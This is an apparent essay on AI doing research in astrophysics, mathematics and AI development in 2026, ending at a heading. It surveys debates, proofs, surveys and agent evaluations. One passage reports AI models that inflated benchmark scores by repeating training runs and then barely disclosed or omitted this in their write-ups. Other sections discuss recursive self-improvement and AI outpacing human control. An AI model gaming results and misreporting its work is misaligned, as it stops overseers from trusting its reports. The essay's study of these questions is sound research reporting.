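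David Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, starts from the claim that astrophysics has no "clinical value". A drug may fail if biologists are wrong about how a protein works, but nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He makes an exception for spotting asteroids that might hit the Earth. He therefore argues that the short-term results of astrophysics matter less than the people who produce them. He also holds, following Kant, that people are always ends and never merely means, so a professor should give a student a task because the student will benefit from it. Students can only become astrophysicists by doing new research, which they cannot do if a machine has done it for them.

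His most provocative claim is that astrophysicists don't do research to find out the answers. He argues that anyone able to get a PhD in the subject could earn enough elsewhere to employ several astrophysicists, who would find the answers faster. This is probably the weakest part of the essay, because few people with doctorates could earn that much, and someone can want both to know the answer and to be the person who works it out. Thurston's similar view that mathematicians want understanding is easier to accept, since people who want to understand something usually do care about the answer. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Harvard and Smithsonian astrophysics centre, told Sokol that she loves "to chase the truth". She thinks it rather narcissistic to hold back a faster route to the truth so that people can feel they discovered it.

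Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. Under the first, "let-them-cook", astrophysicists would let AI design, carry out and write up as many projects as it could. He grants that this would produce knowledge and satisfy the public's love of astronomy. But he estimates that a model can finish a project about 100,000 times faster than a person, and that American astronomers have enough computers to run about 10,000 copies. AI could then write papers at up to a billion times the rate of one human. Astrophysicists, who have a duty to check and cite relevant work, could never keep up. Hogg suspects the estimate is wrong, because there may not be a billion good ideas a year, but even then AI would get to most of the good ones first. People would be left reading about astrophysics, and eventually nobody would know how to do it.

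The second policy, "ban-and-punish", would forbid all but the most menial uses. It would preserve nearly everything Hogg values, but astrophysicists would have to police each other with detection tools that keep falling behind the models. They would also waste public money by working inefficiently and lose the academic freedom to choose their own tools. Hogg thinks support for a ban is strongest in traditional humanities such as English and history, but he calls his evidence anecdotal. A survey of historians would be much better evidence than an astrophysicist's impression of other departments.

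He is not confident in any middle way, but he likes a colleague's suggestion to treat a model like a colleague who isn't a co-author. You might ask such a colleague to help speed up your code or find a paper, but not to write your introduction.

Much of the case against delegating astrophysics entirely to AI depends on the field's lack of clinical value. Hogg accepts that there is more room for debate in a science whose results help people, so a cancer researcher could agree with the whole argument and still delegate everything she can.

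### Interpretation and training

Natalie Hogg's *Agentic research is oxymoronic* (2026) gives the clearest reason for delegating code but not interpretation. Hogg, a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge, once wanted a ban, then used AI agents almost daily for eight months. She still uses them for what she calls grunt work, such as debugging. In her view, researchers can delegate a computation because they can verify the result, but an interpretation has no correct answer to check it against, so the only way to question one is to interpret the data yourself. She concludes that anyone who can judge an agent's interpretation should have written it, and that anyone who can't judge it cannot honestly take responsibility for it.

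The second half of that conclusion is hard to dispute, but the first half seems too strong. A supervisor who corrects a student's interpretation could produce one herself, yet nobody thinks she should therefore have done it alone. The student learns from being corrected, which may be a good reason to treat the agent differently, but that is an argument about training.

Peiris (2026), in *Large language models are not the problem*, also distinguishes "automating astrophysics" from "augmenting astrophysicists". She uses Claude to test her arguments, and her team uses AI to write code, which they review and check against known cases before relying on it. She shares the worry about systems that run a study from start to finish, because nobody may then understand how the question led to the conclusion. But she thinks critics project this worry onto much more ordinary uses.

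Some astrophysicists already go further. Sokol reports that many hand over literature searches, code, proposals for telescope time and first readings of their colleagues' proposals, and that some have AI solve scientific problems. Alyssa Goodman's group at Harvard had struggled for years to isolate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms in its data. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes, and the group planned several papers on the results. This fits Natalie Hogg's rule fairly well, since the group delegated a calculation and kept the question and the papers for itself. Garraffo had less luck when she asked Claude for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. It wrote an impressive-looking paper, but when she read it she realised that it only restated existing ideas. Someone with less experience might have believed the paper, though newer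 models may well do better.

Students may not gain that experience if agents do their work. In his blog post *the machines are fine*, Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at Berkeley, imagines a PhD student called Bob who lets an agent do his work for a year. Bob finishes his project, but without the agent he is "still a first-year student who hasn't started yet". Peiris replies to this kind of worry that supervisors with too many students were already teaching them to execute rather than think. She is probably right, but poor training in the past is little reason to expect students to learn more when an agent does the executing. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, Garraffo's deputy, admitted to Sokol that he could turn many of the things he discusses with students into prompts and get results much faster, though he had not wanted to say so in front of the students.

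Rao (2026), in *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, welcomes what the others fear. He assumes, as a deliberate exaggeration, that astrophysicists now write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can write papers but cannot do astrophysics. If so, handing the papers to AI would free people for creative work. He expects postdoctoral jobs to disappear and thinks people may earn their PhDs while already employed as astrophysicists. His optimism depends on the second assumption, for which he admits he has no rigorous proof. His main example is a paper on the binary star Cygnus X-3 whose sole author thanked ChatGPT and Gemini for help with editing and formatting, which even most sceptics in these fields accept.

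## Mathematicians in 2026: AI proofs, declarations and daily practice

Mathematicians were already finding out what they would lose if AI did their research, a question astrophysicists were still debating. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Thousands of mathematicians signed statements of concern, and one published a case for total opposition. Many mathematicians also used AI in their own research, often without enjoying it.

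### May to July: two counterexamples and a declaration

In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots can be exactly 1 centimetre apart when you draw *n* dots on a sheet of paper. A row of evenly spaced dots gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős found grids that do slightly better and guessed that nothing does much better. He conjectured that for any positive number ε, however small, the count stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. The model showed that some arrangements exceed this limit.

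Several mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, mathematicians called the result outstanding and a milestone. One of them, Thomas Bloom, expected similar successes in many other areas within months or years.

On 2 June, sixteen researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The Washington Post reported more than 2,300 signatories, and the number later passed 2,600.

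According to the working group, mathematicians value proofs for making people certain of a result and showing them why it is true. They also value that named authors answer for a proof and that, in principle, anyone can check it without secret knowledge or special equipment. The group argues that AI threatens all of these qualities, for example by producing convincing but faulty arguments and by using people's work without citing it. Yet the Leiden Declaration forbids very little, and someone who signed it could still delegate an entire proof to AI. It says mathematicians should disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for the result and give credit only to people. It adds that learned societies might require a human description of an AI proof's central arguments.

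The declaration addressed AI as it was in May 2026, when faulty proofs that looked right were a major worry. By the autumn, many mathematicians seemed more worried about having too many correct proofs to read.

*The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), a warning dated 7 July, describes how the mathematician Ronnie Cheng finished a specialised paper in combinatorics and, before releasing it, gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. Cheng and two colleagues reported that Danus solved it and wrote up an equivalent proof without having seen Cheng's. The problem wasn't famous, which Weinreich thought made the experiment more alarming, because most research papers are about problems like this one.

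Later that month, Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps built from polynomials. Such a map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and you can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The conjecture was that if you can undo a polynomial map near every point, you can undo it everywhere at once. To refute it, you need a map that can be undone near every point but sends two different points to the same place. Fable found one in three dimensions that fitted into a tweet. As Weinreich says, the example is easy to verify by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI.

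Terence Tao spoke about AI a few days later, on 24 July, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) describes the lecture as gloomier than anything Tao had said on the subject before. He called the situation "a very confusing mess" and advised mathematicians to ask themselves why they do mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, had announced the day before Tao's lecture that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Tsimerman had already stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career.

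### Weinreich's case for total opposition

Weinreich wrote the first draft of his essay between 24 July and 1 August. He argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all and should oppose its development.

His main argument is that a paper matters because it certifies that its author has done some mathematics and completely understood a piece of it, which a paper written by an AI system cannot do. He points out that mathematicians invite each other to speak about whatever they last proved, however unimportant, and let graduate students choose their own problems. Like Thurston, he concludes that they value doing mathematics more than having the answers.

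Tao had suggested that some of the prestige of finding a proof should go to the people who verify it and explain it in terms other mathematicians understand. Weinreich objects that people understand best what they have written up themselves, so reading an AI's proof is a poor substitute for writing one. He also expects AI to take over the explaining. Tao had posted an explanation of the Jacobian counterexample on his blog, but disclosed that it reported ideas he had got from AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but nobody would admire him for it.

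The comparison seems unfair to Tao, who can follow the moves. Someone who works through an AI's explanation may come to understand the counterexample, regardless of who had the ideas first. But Weinreich has a good point about jobs, since a university has little reason to pay people to pass on explanations it could get directly from the AI.

The rest of the essay is political. Weinreich believes that AI companies are endangering everyone by trying to automate AI research, and that the public will blame mathematicians who helped advertise those companies. He also argues that a self-governing profession can change its own incentives, so mathematicians don't have to use AI to keep up, as he thinks Tao and Tsimerman both assume. He wants departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotions.

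Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite results that others had obtained with AI. By the end of the year, avoiding such results would have been difficult in some fields. Another of Weinreich's proposals, to replace authorship with "co-ownership", doesn't have this problem. Anyone could claim co-ownership of a paper, even after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as people now expect its author to. Journals could try this whether or not they accept AI-written papers.

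### Navier–Stokes and the medallists' statement

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. An argument over credit began at once. Howlett writes that mathematicians had used an "opaque combination" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a controversy over authorship and standards.

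The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine reports that the audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions.

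On 9 September, more than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which aims to protect human mathematicians from the threats AI poses. It grew out of roughly 150 emails Weinreich received about his essay, so its founders had begun preparing it before the Navier–Stokes news. It had about 700 members by late September.

A much larger group supported *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that 25 Fields medallists published on 11 September. The medallists claim that mathematicians want understanding, and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. This proxy used to work fairly well, because people could rarely solve a famous problem without understanding something new. AI companies can now supply the solution without the understanding. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the medallists think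 the "mass production" of proofs endangers the human culture of mathematics, and that they see mathematics as a test case for other professions and for society as a whole.

Tao was among them, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. He wrote that the situation had since become much worse, and that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. About 8,000 people had endorsed the statement by late September. On 21 September, nine leading mathematicians set up an advisory group to guide AI companies on these questions.

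### Replies to the medallists

Not every prominent mathematician agreed with the statement. Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, wrote a blog post explaining why he hadn't signed it. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, accepted that mathematics is about understanding but found the statement naive. His reply appears in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. He writes that nobody should be surprised that corporations and mathematicians have different goals. He also argues that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce, so it is odd to blame machines for producing them efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand changes to how mathematicians judge each other.

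Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomed AI proofs in a reply on the same page. His argument has several parts:

1. What mathematicians accept as a proof has changed before, for example when they began to use computers.
2. No single person fully understands some human proofs either. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages by many people.
3. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, so relying on formally verified AI proofs just gives them more tools.
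4. If mathematics is about discovering what is true, a truth is worth having even when nobody understands it.

He adds that finding one's longitude at sea once took great skill, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it.

The third point is less convincing than it looks, because a mathematician who cites a theorem without reading the proof can usually find somebody who understands it, which may not be possible with an AI proof. The longitude comparison has a similar weakness. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and few would have missed the calculation, whereas many mathematicians enjoy looking for proofs. Nguyen's fourth point is harder to answer, and physicists and engineers who use a theorem may well agree with it. However, he works for a company that competes to produce AI proofs.

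In *Mathematics of the Future* (5 October 2026), Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT's mathematics department treat research by AI as a fact and ask how the profession should change. They expect the end of an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians build careers on being the first to prove results. Mathematicians would instead earn respect for understanding, judgement, vision and communication. They would explore and interpret what AI finds, repair and formalise older papers, and work with AI in research groups that carefully check its output.

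Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect that mathematicians will still have jobs. Somebody has to decide which questions matter. Students want human teachers, and universities change slowly. Donors have endowed some posts for academic mathematics, and universities generally can't use that money for anything else. Each reason could preserve some posts, but mostly for people who teach or already have a permanent job, so these reasons would help a 26-year-old looking for a research position less. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that no meaningful long-term prediction is possible.

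They also respect colleagues who refuse to use AI, sometimes called "AI vegans". The term has caught on enough that MIT's news office used it in a report on a panel of leading mathematicians in November (Chu 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), the head of the French Mathematical Society, compares AI use to doping and wants mathematicians to end the race to publish, so that nobody needs AI to keep up. One reader objected that governments would lose interest in slower mathematics, and that mathematicians had told governments for decades that mathematical progress benefits the rest of science. Gallagher's plan depends on persuading funders as well as mathematicians, which may be easier in France than in the United States.

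### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written solutions to open problems, but sources differ on how many. The blog Proofs and Prompts collected responses under the title *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Its count of solutions is only a loose minimum, because the problems mentioned there are numbered as high as 335. Three mathematicians at MIT, whose survey is discussed below, write of more than 700 solved problems. DeMillo and Lipton's figure of 722 manuscripts is probably the most precise, but the number of problems may differ because one manuscript may settle several.

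Lean had verified 162 manuscripts, about 22% of the total. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), these included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about the optimisation problems that computers can't solve even approximately. People still had to check the other 560 manuscripts by reading them or translating them into a formal language. Henry Wilton, who cared about at least a dozen of the problems, took a quick look and found that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality". He expected checking and digesting the proofs on those problems to take months.

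The results impressed even people who disliked how OpenAI had released them. Xiaolei Wu, who studies groups, the algebraic structures used to describe symmetry, found almost all the major open problems in the field on the list. Wu had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two unrelated problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Tim Santens had considered another result, a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis, science fiction.

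Wilton mainly objected to how OpenAI had published. The company named no authors, submitted nothing to journals, and didn't explain how it had chosen the problems or how often its models had failed. Without the failure rate, nobody can tell how good the models are. He also argued that mathematicians had built up open problems over decades as goals and as a measure of progress, and that OpenAI had used up many of them in one day. In June, the Leiden group had asked for results to go through peer review, with press releases and blog posts only in support.

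The release confirmed one doctoral student's decision to leave academia. Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) is an anonymous letter from the student, who had "fully intended" to have an academic career and was heartbroken to give it up. The student attributed the decision to the profession becoming unrecognisable and to how fast a company could change a whole discipline, rather than to job insecurity or AI's superior ability.

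### The Riemann hypothesis

In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. One version says that a standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers there are below a number *x* has an error never much larger than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

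Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). They proved a more general statement that implies it, and wrote the proof in Lean. Members of the community that maintains Lean and its mathematics library then independently compiled the code and confirmed that it passed. A month earlier, Tao had estimated that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis around 2050.

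The proof is about 17 million lines long, nearly 300 times as long as Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably understand little by the end. When the news broke, nobody could explain why the hypothesis was true. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a guide that translates the code into the ordinary language of number theory.

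Reactions were again divided. DeepTech reports that Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist who was founding a journal for AI-assisted mathematics, called the proof a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like physics and chemistry, with machines giving the answer first and people working out why it is true and asking new questions. An Italian mathematician who had worked alone on the hypothesis for nearly twelve years rushed to release his unfinished manuscript. On 13 November the German Mathematical Society declared that mathematicians do much more than check what machines produce. It called on the profession to create better conditions for younger researchers, who are under the most pressure to prove themselves.

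### What early-career mathematicians think

Three MIT mathematicians, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), surveyed graduate students and postdocs, who had been largely missing from the public debate. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* reports 268 responses collected between 17 September and 8 October. The project began as a survey of their own department. They then asked colleagues at other universities to send an online form to their departments, and the form also spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences. About 85% of respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

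Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an "informal temperature check". Nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it, and those who were upset may have been more likely to reply. The survey also opened nine days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, but almost everyone answered before the October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The paper shows most of its results only as charts, whose figures Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, report:

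| Question | More negative answers | More positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job (one that can become permanent) | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research (people who use it) | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

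The 69.9% had become less likely to stay, by their own estimate, but did not necessarily plan to leave. A student whose estimated chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% would be included in that figure. Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so.

Respondents used AI a good deal despite disliking it. Among the 227 who said what they used it for, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors, 54% to prove particular results and 13% to generate complete proofs. The 54% is about 123 people, so at least 46% of all the young mathematicians surveyed had delegated some proving to AI, the task that senior mathematicians were defending in public.

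Competition seems to explain much of this. One respondent would have preferred never to use AI but felt pressure to keep up with those who did, and would gladly have followed a rule limiting everyone's use. Another said an adviser expected heavy use. Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves.

Some mathematicians were happy with the results of using AI because they understood papers faster, got stuck less often or could work on several problems at once. One had used it to solve several research questions and was excited to see the answers, but missed the struggle. Another had overlooked obvious ideas because the AI hadn't suggested them, and explained that someone given five ideas finds it hard to keep looking for a sixth.

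AI also made people more secretive. About three quarters of respondents would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. In one case, a research group told a visiting student about a problem it had agreed to solve with little help from AI, and the student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Several respondents had become reluctant to share unfinished work, and one thought it was no longer safe to list open problems at the end of a paper. This secrecy could do lasting damage, because mathematicians have traditionally learned from each other by talking about problems they haven't solved.

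### Would they want a career in digestion?

Brandenberger and colleagues also used the survey to test the idea that people could specialise in digesting AI proofs. They defined digestion as everything between a proof's formal validation and the community's deep understanding of it, such as giving talks, writing survey articles and contributing to textbooks. They asked respondents whether they would still want a career in mathematics if digestion became the main creative task. According to DeepTech, more than half said no.

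Respondents most often named understanding a field deeply, and creating or appreciating beauty, as their favourite parts of mathematics, with solving problems third. But many seem to think they can reach a deep understanding only by looking for a proof themselves, which may be why digestion doesn't appeal to them more. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across and see that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the walls of the valley, so you don't know why the bridge had to be there.

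If this is right, and AI does the proving while people do the explaining, there will eventually be too few people who can explain. The evidence for this claim is mostly introspection, though, and mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from other people's proofs. The outcome may depend largely on whether students still solve enough problems themselves to learn how to explain proofs. One respondent suggested that supervisors keep giving doctoral students small projects even when ChatGPT could do them, because the respondent's own first paper had come from doing a tedious calculation for an older student.

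Others doubted that anyone would fund digestion on a large scale, and one noted that the people recommending it mostly had tenure. One resented several professors giving them AI proofs to check, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Another rejected the word "digestion" as AI companies' vocabulary. A few people didn't mind the prospect at all. One had never cared much about personally advancing the subject and wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

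In mid-October the Simons Foundation announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to fund workshops, checks of AI-assisted results and the development of standards. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that the money would pay for a few dozen two-year postdocs across all of mathematics.

### New rules for papers and jobs

Theoretical computer scientists, who also prove theorems, have introduced some of the most concrete rules. STOC, one of their leading conferences, adopted an experimental policy for 2027. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use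 AI.

These rules let people delegate the proof but require them to understand it. A respondent to the MIT survey had suggested the same condition for journals. The video doesn't show that a proof is correct, so reviewers still have to check it, and an author could read out a script written by AI. But the video and the public list do put authors' reputations at risk, because any expert can see which authors couldn't explain their own papers. The policy hasn't kept submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 for previous conferences. A limit of five papers stops only the most prolific authors, and most people can probably write several more papers with AI before they reach it.

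Hiring is harder to reform because committees have long used publications as evidence of ability. One respondent pointed out that established professors had proved themselves before AI, and wondered how a committee would recognise a good young mathematician whose papers an AI could replicate. *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports a proposal from theory faculty. Committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them. This would remove most of the reward for producing papers in bulk.

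Etingof and Gerovitch would go further and judge candidates through talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, with papers as only part of the evidence. Bluffing through an hour of questions is much harder than bluffing through a recorded video. But a committee with several hundred applicants can question only a few at length, so it will probably still use papers to decide whom to invite.

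## AI researchers automating their own field, 2023 to 2026

Researchers at the leading AI companies now let agents write their code, run their experiments and monitor the training of new models, often using several agents at a time. Many AI researchers also consider the automation of AI research one of the greatest dangers AI poses. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build an even better one. If this process sped up until it no longer needed people, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

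### What AI researchers expected

In 2023, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. They thought AI might be able to download and retrain a language model by itself as soon as 2028, but agents were already doing this in experiments by the summer of 2026. The researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

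Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most thought it would make other risks worse by speeding everything up, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only six mentioned losing their jobs or their relevance, which worries mathematicians a great deal. (The interviewers asked about risks and regulation, though, and not about careers.)

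The 80% figure can't be generalised to all AI researchers because of how the participants were recruited. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who write about intelligence explosions, or know people who do, are more likely than their colleagues to take them seriously. Field and colleagues tried to counteract this by approaching critics and asking participants to recommend people who disagreed with them.

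The interviewers invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. The share of all those invited who were this worried could be anywhere from 11%, if nobody who didn't take part agreed with the twenty, to 97%, if all of them did. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of why people worry than of how many do.

The contrast between companies and universities is somewhat more informative, because both groups answered the same questions. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. But the comparison is between seven current company researchers and nine academics, five of them PhD students. The participant list doesn't show how each person was recruited, so the company researchers may have come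 disproportionately from safety circles. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories for their charts, and did not measure how closely independent readers would agree when classifying the interviews.

Participants gave several explanations for the divide, which could all be true. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be false. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Even among the sceptics, only two participants clearly ruled out recursive self-improvement.

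### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI in May 2026 that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now coded entirely through AI. He said they increasingly let AI write the tests and check the code as well (*Automating AI Research*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the median had risen to $2,400.

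OpenAI classified the work researchers used agents for with a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they also did much more experiment monitoring and technical troubleshooting, and one team had stopped holding its sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a similar division of labour across AI companies, although in some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas.

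In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success depended heavily on the kind of task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for inference, or running a finished model (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

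These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so agents could not necessarily do 46% of all the research at OpenAI. The figure overstates the share they could do if researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect agents to complete, and it understates progress since March if researchers have tried harder tasks as the agents improved.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks and needs ten minutes to check each result. Checking takes her 100 minutes, and she saves about 14 hours on the four or five tasks that succeed. But this works only if she notices the failures and doesn't have to keep stepping in. Researchers were still supervising much of the longer work they delegated. According to OpenAI's September post, over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more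 than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its agents are useful, although it did publish the 75% failure rate.

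### Three tests of how much agents can do

Between July and October 2026, three groups outside the leading companies tested whether AI could take over more than coding. Their results look contradictory at first.

The most favourable evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn devised eight problems from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The model could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 experts the same coding agent and limits, with at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

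Researchers compared how much computing the model and the experts needed to reach the same score, so a model that needed half as much as an expert was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, including salary.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

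*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%. Fable's method brought no improvement.

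Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A researcher who delegated this project would therefore have had to check every result.

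Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 write their own papers on these questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

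The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without help, although people had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original authors.

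When the first experiments gave disappointing results, the agents dropped their more ambitious ideas, though the tests were too small to settle much. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again, and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

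Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, and the reviewers' main complaints, such as broad conclusions from a few hand-picked examples, don't seem to be matters of taste.

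### Why the results differ

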